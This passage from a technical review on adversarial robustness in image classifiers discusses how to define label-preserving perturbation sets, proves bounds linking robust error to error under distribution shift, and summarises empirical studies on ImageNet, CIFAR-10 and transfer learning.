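Such a set can still include very large perturbations. Suppose the true boundary runs north to south, 2 units east of x. Moving 1 unit east has a threat of ½, while moving 10 units west has a threat of 0. An ℓ2 ball around x that included the westward move would extend far past the boundary. However, the measure overstates the threat of moves parallel to the boundary. Moving 10 units due north never crosses the boundary but has a threat of 2.5, because the move has a component in north-easterly directions, which do cross it.

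All this requires the true labelling function, so the practical version uses the directions from x to training examples with other labels. In experiments on ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues found that the resulting sets included heavy noise, blur and compression but left out changes that alter the label. The guarantee no longer holds with this approximation, because a perturbation can change the label in a direction where no training example lies, as when someone paints a small object out of a photograph.

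### Generative models

Another approach allows only changes that produce realistic images, instead of limiting pixel distance. It assumes that real images lie on a manifold, a low-dimensional surface inside the space of all possible pixel values. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found that ordinary attacks move images off this surface almost at a right angle. They then searched for errors on the surface itself. They define an on-manifold adversarial example as an image that the model gets wrong even though its original label is still the most probable one under the true data distribution.

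Stutz and colleagues could guarantee the true label of an attacked image for one dataset, which they made from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. A program moved, sheared, resized and rotated each letter. An attack that changes only the settings of these transformations leaves the letter and font the same, so the image keeps its label.

For real images, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative network for each class. An encoder turns an image of an 8, say, into a short list of numbers, the attacker changes these numbers slightly, and a decoder turns them back into an image. The label is supposed to stay the same because this decoder learned only from 8s, but that training doesn't guarantee that it will produce only 8s. Some results look sensible, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. However, the decoder only approximates the true manifold, and Stutz and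 colleagues acknowledge that its images sometimes fall outside it, as with one irregular "A".

Attacks restricted to the manifold leave out off-manifold inputs such as the noise-covered panda, so they also test a different kind of error. Stutz and colleagues argue that errors on the manifold are essentially ordinary test errors, and training against these attacks did improve test accuracy.

### Perceptual distances and indiscriminability

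Several groups have replaced pixel distance with a distance computed by a neural network, on the theory that such networks represent images somewhat as people see them. DreamSim, which Muthukumar and colleagues describe as the best of these, was trained on a large set of human judgements about which images look alike. In their ImageNet tests, it was about as good as projected displacement at telling safe changes from unsafe ones. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that all such distances are vulnerable to adversarial attack. An attacker may be able to find an image that the network places close to the original but a person does not.

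Even a distance that matched human perception exactly would measure how similar two inputs are, not whether they have the same label. Two photographs of pandas can look very different, and a small change to a handwritten 3 can make it a 5.

Looking natural is also separate from keeping the true label. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people to rate how modified images looked after six attacks that change colours or use image generators, with no limit on pixel distance. People noticed the changes made by all six. That doesn't make the attacks unfair, since a strangely coloured car is still a car. An image can also look unmodified even though the attack has changed what it shows, because the raters judge each image by itself. Fazlija and colleagues therefore make label preservation a separate condition in their definition, and define it by the label that most human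 annotators would choose.

A stricter approach counts only changes that a person can't detect. Kamberov, in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, calls two inputs indiscriminable if a person can't tell, at a given moment, that they are distinct. Each is then a Doppelgänger of the other, and a robust classifier gives every input the same label as its Doppelgängers.

A classifier with more than one label can't always meet the requirement to give the same label to inputs that people can't tell apart (Doppelgängers). Suppose people can't feel a difference in weight of less than 2%. Starting from a 4 kg parcel, one can reach 6 kg in 21 steps that are each too small to feel. Any classifier that calls the first parcel light and the last one heavy must therefore give different labels to two parcels that feel the same. Kamberov calls such a classification problem not well defined. A robust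 classifier with m labels exists only if the inputs fall into at least m groups that no chain of Doppelgängers connects. The parcels form only one group, even though scales could show which label is correct for each. The requirement therefore assumes that the true label never depends on a difference too small for people to notice. There is also no formula for which images people can tell apart, and what a person can discriminate depends on the context.

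### Asking people

People can check labels directly, though only for a sample of images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, at the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. Their model kept 73.71% accuracy under a strong set of attacks, the best result at the time, and misclassified the other 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team labelled all of these misclassified images and marked each answer as high or low confidence. GPT-4 also labelled them. The three people then labelled the same images without the perturbations.

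On average, the people gave the original label for about 64% of the attacked images. If they would also have been right about all 7,371 images that the model got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. To separate unlucky guesses from images that had really lost their label, Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The test set then divides as follows:

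| Attacked test images | Number |
|---|---|
| Model correct | 7,371 |
| Model wrong, original label still valid | 1,902 |
| Model wrong, no clear object ("ambiguous") | about 443 |
| Model wrong, and most people made the same mistake ("deceptive") | about 284 |

The original label no longer held for 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, and just under 3% seem to have acquired a new one. This happened at less than a third of the radius that half the class gap would allow. Without the invalid images, the model's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. A formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to many training runs predicts that robust accuracy on this benchmark will level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power.

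These figures could be too high or too low. People's accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, which implies that they also got more than a tenth of the unaltered versions wrong. Some of the 727 were probably unrecognisable before the attack, since CIFAR-10 images are tiny. On the other hand, the attacks were designed to fool the model, and attacks designed to change what people see might succeed on more images. The three raters were also colleagues who knew the purpose of the study, so they were not ideal for the task.

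Other evidence suggests that these label changes aren't specific to one model. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025), a lecture audience chose from a short list of labels for two images, each perturbed by at most 8/255. Most called a house a road and a sea a mountain, as the attacked model had. Two images are weak evidence, but *L-WISE* (2024) also uses small perturbations to change what people see, in its case to make the correct category easier to recognize. Fort and Bartoldson et al. both attacked unusually robust models, and work that Bartoldson et al. cite found that attacks on such models fool people more easily. The share of invalid images may therefore be lower for weaker models.

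### Which substitutes are good enough

Using a robust classifier instead of people to label the images would save labour, but a large recent study suggests that current ones can't replace people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which made two of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers confidently disagree, for instance about whether it showed a lion or a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. The majority view of the other participants correctly predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, while the classifiers did so between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made with them.

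The average over the four models in that last result had to be about 50%, because whichever label a person chose, exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers had chosen it too. But none of the four was much closer to people than the others. Seventeen other robust models provide a better test, because Reznik and colleagues had not used them to make any of the pictures. On the same pictures, these models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures are deliberately hard cases, but they are still relevant because attackers also look for hard cases.

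For most purposes, a small fixed radius makes the circularity harmless once people have labelled a sample of the attacked images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the correction is about six percentage points for a very robust model. That matters a good deal when judging whether the benchmark is nearly solved, but very little when comparing a model at 40% with one at 60%. The size of the correction is known only for that dataset, radius and model. Transformations that preserve the label by construction, such as moving a letter of known identity, are also safe, but they cover few of the changes a model's inputs will undergo.

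Class-specific generators and learned perceptual distances depend on a second network, which makes its own mistakes and which an attacker can target. Adaptive radii and projected displacement need no second network, but in practice they infer where labels change from the positions of labelled examples in pixel space, much as a nearest-neighbour classifier does, so they make the same errors. Researchers can still use any of these methods to propose a perturbation set, provided people then label a sample of the inputs that attackers find in it.

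## What adversarial robustness can prove about shifted data

Most shifted data involve no attacker, but a model that gives the right answer everywhere in S(x) does so however the input was produced. For example, a model that classifies a photograph correctly under every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value also classifies it correctly when a new camera records each value five levels brighter. Adversarial robustness therefore provably limits errors on shifted data, as long as the shift is small enough to keep inputs within S(x).

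### Pairing shifted inputs with ordinary ones

Let D be the training distribution and D′ the shifted one. Pair each shifted example (x′, y′) with an ordinary example (x, y), so that the ordinary halves of the pairs follow D and the shifted halves follow D′. (Mathematicians call this a coupling.) In the camera example, x′ is a picture from the new camera, and x is the picture the old camera would have taken of the same scene. Suppose that in every pair x′ lies in S(x) and the two labels agree. Then:

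1. If the model gets x′ wrong, then f(x′) differs from y′, which is also y.
2. Since x′ is in S(x), the set S(x) contains an input that the model doesn't label y, so x counts towards robust error.
3. Every error on shifted data therefore has a partner that counts towards robust error, so shifted error is at most robust error.

If the model's robust error at 8/255 is 30%, the model labels at least 70% of the new camera's pictures correctly. We can know this without collecting any of those pictures, and the argument holds for any network.

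When the perturbation sets are balls of radius ε, the same result can be put in terms of a distance between distributions. The ∞-Wasserstein distance W∞(D, D′) is the smallest ε for which some pairing leaves no pair more than ε apart, where pairs with different labels count as infinitely far apart. Robust error is then the worst ordinary error on any distribution within ε of D:

$$R_S(f)=\sup_{D':\,W_\infty(D,D')\le\varepsilon}\ \Pr_{(x',y')\sim D'}\big[f(x')\neq y'\big]$$

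The pairing argument shows that no distribution in this range gives an error higher than the adversarial risk on D. An attacker can reach this bound by replacing each x with a misclassified member of its ball wherever there is one. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) shows that the altered inputs form a distribution within the allowed distance of D, and that the model's ordinary risk on it equals its adversarial risk on D. Pydi and Jog (2022) make the equivalence rigorous in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, after noting that some earlier definitions of adversarial risk were not.

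Accuracy under attack is also accuracy under the worst shift of a given size. But the shift caused by a new camera isn't chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses, so even where the guarantee applies, the true error may be far below the guaranteed limit.

### When the pairing is incomplete

Real shifts rarely allow a perfect pairing. In any given pair, an error on x′ has one of three explanations: x′ is outside S(x), or it is inside but has a different label from x, or it is inside with the same label and x counts towards robust error. The probability that at least one of these happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so:

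$$\underbrace{\Pr[f(x')\neq y']}_{\text{shifted error}}\ \le\ \underbrace{R_S(f)}_{\text{robust error}}+\underbrace{\Pr[x'\notin S(x)]}_{\text{unmatched share}}+\underbrace{\Pr[x'\in S(x),\ y'\neq y]}_{\text{relabelled share}}$$

This holds for every pairing, so one may choose whichever gives the lowest total.

Suppose a model has a robust error of 30%. In the new data, 60% of the inputs are sketches that resemble no ordinary photograph pixel by pixel, and another 2% lie inside their partners' perturbation sets but have different labels. The bound on shifted error is 30% + 60% + 2% = 92%. This guarantees only 8% accuracy, less than the 10% expected from guessing among ten equally common classes. Even a model with no robust error would have a bound of 62%, because the bound counts every unmatched input as an error. The model may classify most of the sketches correctly, but its adversarial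 robustness can't prove that it does.

An ordinary network with a robust error near 100% has no guarantee under any shift, but it may still do well on many of them, so a bad bound is not evidence of a bad model. Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed a simplified network that predicts a number instead of a class. The shift adds a random change to each input, comparable in size to the input but independent of it. They proved that adding parameters can substantially reduce the loss on shifted data, whereas earlier work had shown that it makes such models more vulnerable to attack. The important difference is that an attacker's change depends on the input and the model, and this random change does not.

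New photographs of the same classes mostly fall in the unmatched share. In practice, researchers measure robust error on a fixed set of test images, so a new photograph of a panda has a match only if one of those images is within eight levels of it in every one of thousands of pixel values. A photograph of a different panda in a different place won't be that close. Even the same photograph moved sideways by one pixel usually fails to match, because at any sharp edge a dark value replaces a light one.

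In principle, the partner could be any photograph that D might produce, including ones nobody has taken. If the new photographs came from exactly the same process as the old ones, each could be its own partner at distance zero. But a process that produces daytime photographs from Europe will almost never produce a near-copy of a night-time photograph from Peru. Nobody can check such a pairing directly, because only samples from the two processes are available. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) mentions a related result that if inputs can be arbitrarily large, no W∞ ball of any radius around a finite sample contains the distribution that produced it. Pixel values are bounded, so a large enough ball around a sample of images would contain the distribution, but it would also contain images of every other class.

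### Limiting the average change

One distant pair in a million is enough to make W∞ large. A looser approach limits the average distance between partners, so some pairs can be far apart. The simplest such result follows from the bound above. Suppose the average ℓ2 distance is 0.1 and every pair has matching labels. Then at most 20% of the pairs can be more than 0.5 apart, because otherwise the average would exceed 0.1. Shifted error is therefore at most the robust error at radius 0.5 plus 20 percentage points.

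Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoid the need for a fixed radius by charging the attacker for distance. Write z for an input with its label, ℓ(z) for the model's loss on it, and c(z, z₀) for the cost of changing z₀ into z. They typically use the squared distance between the inputs as the cost, and make it infinite if the label changes. At a price of γ per unit of cost, the most an attacker can gain from z₀ is:

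$$\phi_\gamma(z_0)=\sup_{z}\big\{\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

For any pair, the loss on the shifted example z is then at most φ_γ(z₀) + γc(z, z₀). Averaging over the pairs shows that if the average cost of the shift is at most ρ, the average loss on shifted data is at most γρ plus the average of φ_γ on ordinary data. Sinha and colleagues use a duality theorem showing that the best choice of γ makes this bound exact. Their training method minimises the average of φ_γ, and they prove that this average can be measured on the training examples, with an added error term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. Around the same time, Staib and Jegelka's *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* also aimed to use Wasserstein distance to reason about perturbations of unseen test data.

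The guarantee requires the loss to be smooth in the input, which rules out ReLU, a very common network component. It also requires the penalty γ to be high enough that the search for the worst change is easy, which limits the method to what Sinha and colleagues call "small to moderate" robustness. In their test on MNIST, the search was provably easy for 98% of the training images. The certificate they plotted stayed above the worst loss they could find on test data, but it left out the error term. They acknowledge that the full bounds may be too large to be useful in security-critical applications.

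Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, start from a model that is already robust. Let κ be the largest change in loss within an ℓ∞ radius of 2r, averaged over n training examples. They compare the average training loss with the worst average loss on any distribution within W∞ distance r of the training distribution. With probability at least 1 − θ, the gap between the two is at most:

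$$\kappa+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{\,2D/r^2+1}\log 2+2\log(1/\theta)}{n}}$$

Here M is the largest possible loss, d is the number of input values, and D is the largest ℓ1 distance between two inputs (the sum of the absolute differences). The κ term gives a more robust model a better guarantee, as one would hope, but the square root is a problem. For CIFAR-10 images with 2r = 8/255, D is 3,072 if the data include both an all-black and an all-white image. The exponent is then about 25 million, and n must have about 95 million digits before the bound falls below M, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The formula supports Yi and colleagues' suggestion that more training data can compensate for high dimension, but the amount needed at this radius is impractical.

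Yi and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for an average distance, which requires robustness at a radius of 2r/κ. For a κ of 0.1, the model has to be robust at 20 times the size of the shift. As κ approaches zero, this radius grows to cover all the data, and the model's loss has to be almost constant. They say both bounds become vacuous for large shifts such as ImageNet-R, whose cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes differ from photographs in most pixels.

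### Certificates for known transformations

Some harmless shifts are very large when measured by pixel distance. Doubling the red in a photograph changes a third of its values, many of them by a lot, but a single number can describe the change. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) measure a shift by the size of such numbers. For colour shifts, three numbers give how many times the red, green and blue values are doubled or halved. The image is then rescaled so that its brightest value is 1.

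Their method applies a random transformation of the same type to each input before classifying it. Suppose the random colour changes are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and consider an image and a colour-shifted copy of it. If the shift between them is small compared with σ, the randomised versions of the two are hard to tell apart, so the classifier must be right about equally often on both. Averaging over all pairs, Kumar and colleagues prove that if the average shift is at most ε, accuracy changes by at most

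$$\psi(\varepsilon)=\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where erf is the standard error function. The guarantee covers adversarial shifts as well as natural ones, and it weakens quickly as the shift approaches σ:

| Average shift ε | Largest possible loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 4.0 percentage points |
| 0.5σ | 19.7 |
| σ | 38.3 |
| 2σ | 68.3 |

A large σ therefore gives a strong guarantee, but the model then has to classify heavily distorted images. Kumar and colleagues used this method to certify accuracy on CIFAR-10 under shifts in colour, in hue, and in brightness and saturation. One of their models keeps a single randomly chosen colour channel and has a certified accuracy of 87.1% however large the colour shift, because scaling the colours has no effect once one channel is left and its brightest value is set to 1. Similarly, rotating the hue by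 a completely random angle makes all hue-shifted copies of an image equivalent, so both certificates work by discarding the information that the shift affects.

These guarantees also require someone to know the transformation in advance and write it as a formula in which two changes in a row are equivalent to a single change. The labels must stay the same, as in the earlier proofs. An image that the transformation can't produce counts as infinitely far away, so if even a small fraction of the shifted data are new photographs, the average distance is infinite and the guarantee disappears. Kumar and colleagues leave weather patterns and facial expressions to future work.

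Changed labels are also a problem for other kinds of certificates. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines certificates for models that may decline to answer, and emphasises that every formal guarantee applies only to the distribution used for certification. When 30% of inputs were outside the tasks a model was meant to handle, the precision of its answers fell to 75.3%. Correcting for the exact new mix restored precision to 93.5%, but the model then answered only 45.5% of inputs. Shifts in which the inputs look the same but the correct answers change were harder still, because they can't be detected from unlabelled inputs. At a severity of 10%, recalibrating on fresh labels made the model decline every input.

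### Random noise

Gaussian noise is the distribution shift most closely linked to adversarial robustness. Suppose we make noisy copies of an image x by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of its n pixel values, and the model misclassifies a fraction μ of the copies. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) asked how close to x the nearest misclassified image must then be, assuming that the noise never changes the true label.

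For a linear model the answer is exact. The boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, so only the part of the noise that points straight at it matters, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is at distance r, noise crosses it with probability Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. Setting this equal to μ and solving for r gives:

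$$r=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so the closest error is 0.23 away. The noise typically has length σ√n, which is about 38.8 for a 224 × 224 colour image (n = 150,528). A model that is right on 99% of the noisy copies therefore has an error about 167 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes the same contrast in neural networks, whose decision boundary usually looks far away in random directions but is very close in a few particular ones.

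The theorem is weaker for neural networks because they aren't linear. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for any model but concerns the distance from the noisy copies to the nearest error. In the example, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, but the original image could be much further from one. To find out whether real networks behave like linear ones, Ford and colleagues compared the noise level at which 1% of copies were misclassified with the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. Most test images on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to the linear prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated most. The errors found were further away than predicted, although the attack may have missed closer ones.

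When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to copies of one panda photograph, a network labelled 0.1% of them "miniature poodle". From that error rate, the linear formula predicts that the nearest image with this wrong label is at distance 0.246 from the original photograph. An attack found one at 0.189, and another attack that could aim for any wrong label found a different error at only 0.024.

The converse would be more useful for predicting shifted accuracy. If a linear model makes no errors within distance r of x, it misclassifies at most Φ(−r/σ) of the noisy copies, which is 0.6% for r = 0.5 and σ = 0.2. For a general network, an error-free ball proves almost nothing about accuracy under such noise. Noise with σ = 0.2 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 11, so a network could be right throughout a ball of radius 0.5 and still be wrong on nearly every noisy copy. The limit of Φ(−r/σ) holds for any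 network if at least half of the noisy copies are at least r from an error, but the usual tests don't measure robustness on noisy images.

Ford and colleagues found that robustness to small adversarial changes does not guarantee robustness to noise. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small ℓ∞ changes but was 78.2% accurate in noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network had apparently learned to round pixel values to black or white, which removes small changes to every pixel but not large ones.

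### Fog, viewpoints and backgrounds

Fog shows why neither the pairing argument nor the noise result extends to most natural shifts. Mixing one fifth white into a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image raises every value from 0.5 to 0.6. That change is about three times the usual ℓ∞ radius, and its ℓ2 distance of 5.54 is about eleven times the usual ℓ2 radius. The foggy image is too far from the original to be matched with it under either perturbation set.

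That distance of 5.54 is also the typical length of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, but noise spreads its length over thousands of random directions, while fog moves the image in only one. If a linear model's boundary is 0.23 from the image, the model misclassifies 1% of noisy copies. Fog will push the image over the same boundary if more than 4.2% of its movement points toward it. That share depends on how much the model relies on overall brightness, which accuracy in noise doesn't measure. In experiments by Yi and colleagues, ℓ∞ adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but lowered accuracy in heavy fog from 67% to 41%.

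A new viewpoint is harder to cover because it shows things that were not in the original picture. For example, no formula can produce the far side of a panda from the pixels of one photograph of its near side.

A new background can break the pairing even when the foreground stays the same. In *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022) consider the perturbations in adversarial training too small for such shifts. They trained with one perturbation shared by all images from the same setting, which raised accuracy on objects with random backgrounds from 71.9% to 72.6%.

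In the extreme case, a model that recognises cows only by the grass around them can have a robust error of zero at 8/255 and still misclassify every cow on a beach. This doesn't contradict the bound, because every beach photograph is unmatched.

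## Measured links between adversarial robustness and accuracy on shifted data

Few natural shifts satisfy the conditions of these proofs, but adversarially robust models might still do better on shifted data for reasons the proofs leave out. Researchers test this by measuring adversarial robustness and accuracy on shifted data across many models and checking whether the two correlate. A generally better model may score higher on every measure, so a correlation means little unless the analysis also accounts for ordinary test accuracy.

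### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two models. Model A scores 80% on the ordinary test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Model B is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points and model A loses only 5, so in one sense A is more robust.

To make this precise, they take models trained without any robustness method and fit a curve β, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a model's ordinary accuracy. (The fit is a straight line on a log-odds scale, where going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%.) Write acc₁ for ordinary accuracy and acc₂ for shifted accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is its height above the curve:

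$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Relative robustness compares a model f′, made with some robustness method, with the same model f made without it:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Suppose model A gets 80% on ordinary data and 75% on shifted data, while model B gets 90% and 76%. If standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy usually get 68% on the shifted data, and those with 90% usually get 79%, then A has an effective robustness of +7 points and B has −3. But if A is the result of applying a robustness method to B, A's relative robustness is −1 point, because the method lowered accuracy on the shifted data from 76% to 75%, and B is the better choice for that data. Taori and colleagues therefore want a robustness method to be positive on both measures.

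The two measures are connected by simple algebra:

$$\tau(f')=\big[\rho(f')-\rho(f)\big]-\big[\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f'))\big]$$

The first bracket is the gain in effective robustness, which is 10 points in the example. The second is the drop in shifted accuracy expected from the drop in ordinary accuracy, which is 11 points. Adversarial training tends to make the second bracket large. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) list the loss of ordinary accuracy as one of the two major limitations of adversarial training.

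Effective robustness is only meaningful if β predicts well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this on more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to old methods such as nearest neighbours. They found that shifted accuracy usually follows ordinary accuracy along a straight line, again after rescaling both. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for:

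| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with simulated fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Images from later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

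Training CIFAR-10 models on less data or for less time lowered their accuracy, but they stayed on the line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on shifted data. On ImageNetV2, the corresponding line explains 99.6% of the variation in accuracy, which leaves only 0.4% for adversarial robustness or any other factor to explain.

The linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data sometimes fails. On tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data, models with 95% ordinary accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to about 95%. Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 was another exception, and it is the shift with the closest theoretical link to adversarial robustness. Shifts like these leave much more variation in accuracy that a second measure could explain.

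### ImageNet models on new photographs

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, and the size of their study still makes it the natural baseline. They measured adversarial robustness by running PGD with four fairly small perturbation sets (ℓ∞ radii of 0.5/255 and 2/255, and ℓ2 radii of 0.1 and 0.5) and averaging the results. They then left out the standard models and correlated the remaining models' effective robustness to these attacks with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

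Adversarial robustness did not predict whether a model would be more accurate on new photographs than expected from its accuracy on the standard test (correlation −0.05). Robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur was a slightly better predictor (0.24).

Low correlations are partly expected because so few models were far from the line. Even the main exceptions, which were trained on much more data, were only one or two points above it. There was room for improvement, since people are about equally accurate on ImageNetV2 and the original test set, but the best of these models only reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

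Individual models show the pattern more clearly than the correlation does. These are three versions of ResNet50, a widely used image network:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Average accuracy under attack | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 21.2% | −0.8 points |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 62.4% | about 60% | +0.5 points |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 47.9% | 47.0% | +1.4 points |

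Adversarial training at 4/255 nearly tripled accuracy under attack but barely changed effective robustness. On new photographs, the trained network does about as well as an undefended network with the same ordinary accuracy, 62%. The standard version of the network is a better choice for classifying such photographs.

### Video frames and renditions

Other shifts gave quite different correlations. The middle column below is for effective robustness to attacks, and the last is for effective robustness to corruptions:

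| Shifted data | Attacks | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | −0.19 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-A | −0.12 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Single video frames (two datasets) | 0.30 and 0.35 | 0.60 and 0.50 |
| Worst of neighbouring video frames (same two datasets) | 0.84 and 0.70 | 0.65 and 0.52 |

The high figures in the last row come from ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Each takes a frame from a video along with up to 20 neighbouring frames that people judged to look similar. A model gets credit only if it classifies all of them correctly, and the baseline is its accuracy on the middle frame alone. Adversarially trained models did better than this baseline predicted, but most of them still did worse than the models they came from:

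| | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Effective robustness, all adversarially trained models | +6.7 points | +4.9 points |
| Effective robustness, ResNet50 versions only | +4.3 | +3.9 |
| Relative robustness, ResNet50 versions only | −8.5 | −0.7 |

The last two rows are the best comparison because they cover the same kind of network. If the standard ResNet50 is close to the line, the algebra above implies that adversarial training lowered expected accuracy by about 13 points on the first dataset and recovered 4.3 of them, and lowered it by about 4.6 points on the second and recovered 3.9. The adversarially trained models are more consistent from frame to frame, but they also make more errors to begin with.

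Adversarial training helped most clearly on ImageNet-R. One adversarially trained model, which also had layers for removing noise from its internal features, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7, so its gain more than offset its lower ordinary accuracy. Another model, trained with AdvProp, which combines ordinary and adversarial images, had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-R of any model without extra training data, at 57.8%, and an effective robustness of 7.5 points. Models with extra data reached an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points, though Taori and colleagues caution that those models' training images may have included renditions.

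These shifts may differ so much from ImageNetV2 because the video tests use neighbouring frames as a perturbation set, which makes them close to tests of adversarial robustness by construction. The new photographs in ImageNetV2, by contrast, are far from the original images in pixel distance.

That explanation doesn't work for ImageNet-R, since a cartoon of a panda is also very far from any photograph of one. A more likely reason is that renditions change an object's texture but mostly keep its shape, and adversarial training may make models rely less on fine texture. Taori and colleagues leave the question open. The gain seems specific to this kind of shift. On ImageNetV2, three adversarially trained models from the same group as the 22.7-point result, with and without the denoising layers, had an effective robustness between −0.1 and +0.6 points. Across all the models, the correlation on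 ImageNet-R is 0.30, which is too weak to identify the good ones.

### Networks fine-tuned for other tasks

Most users of image classifiers rely on transfer learning, fine-tuning an ImageNet network on a smaller dataset. For *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues fine-tuned over 31,000 networks of nine designs. They used 36 datasets grouped into ten tasks. Datasets in the same task share labels but differ in other ways, such as containing sketches instead of photographs. Training on one dataset and testing on another gave 172 pairs.

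For each pair, they ranked the networks by their error on the shifted data and compared this ranking with rankings by several measures taken on ordinary data, including error under ℓ2 attacks of two sizes. They then averaged the rank correlations so that each task counted equally.

Ordinary error was the best predictor of shifted error, with an average correlation of about 0.49. Adversarial error also correlated with shifted error, but less strongly. Wenzel and colleagues then fitted a line from ordinary to shifted accuracy for each pair of datasets and checked whether adversarial error predicted the remaining differences in shifted accuracy. They found that it added "marginal to no information". The same adjustment reduced the correlation between error on corrupted images and shifted error from 0.44 to 0.01.

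A second analysis modelled all the measures using a few underlying factors. Ordinary error, error on corrupted images and adversarial error shared one factor, while a separate factor appeared almost exclusively in the measures taken on shifted data. This fits the idea that adversarial error mostly reflects how well a network performs on ordinary data.

The results behind these averages differ greatly between datasets. In some tasks, such as recognising the same objects in paintings, clip art and photographs, shifted accuracy rose with ordinary accuracy, as Miller and colleagues would predict. On images of car interiors, nearly every network had close to perfect ordinary accuracy, but accuracy in other cars varied widely. For wildlife cameras in new places, shifted accuracy was either very low for every network or had no clear relation to ordinary accuracy. Calibration, which measures whether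 a model's confidence matches how often it is right, had a strong positive correlation with shifted accuracy for the wildlife cameras but a strong negative one for satellite images.

A single average can't rule out that adversarial error helps predict accuracy under some particular shift. But among the measures taken on ordinary data, ordinary error was the best predictor in all ten tasks, and the researchers never found that better ordinary accuracy systematically went with worse shifted accuracy. The most useful predictor of all was accuracy on another shifted dataset from the same task, so someone with a little spare shifted data is better off testing on it than running attacks.

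The training recipes in this study varied in learning rate, number of training rounds and the use of randomly altered images, but did not include adversarial training. The results therefore apply directly only to differences in adversarial error among more or less ordinary networks, whereas Taori and colleagues' adversarially trained models show what happens when a developer sets out to make a network robust. The two studies still agree about natural shifts, which is reassuring.

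There is less evidence about text. Taori and colleagues cite earlier work on one-word substitutions, which found that robustness to artificial substitutions carried over to natural ones only to a limited extent. Their own result for images is similar, but the text finding concerns artificial changes in general, not attacks computed for a particular model.

### Smaller radii and image corruptions

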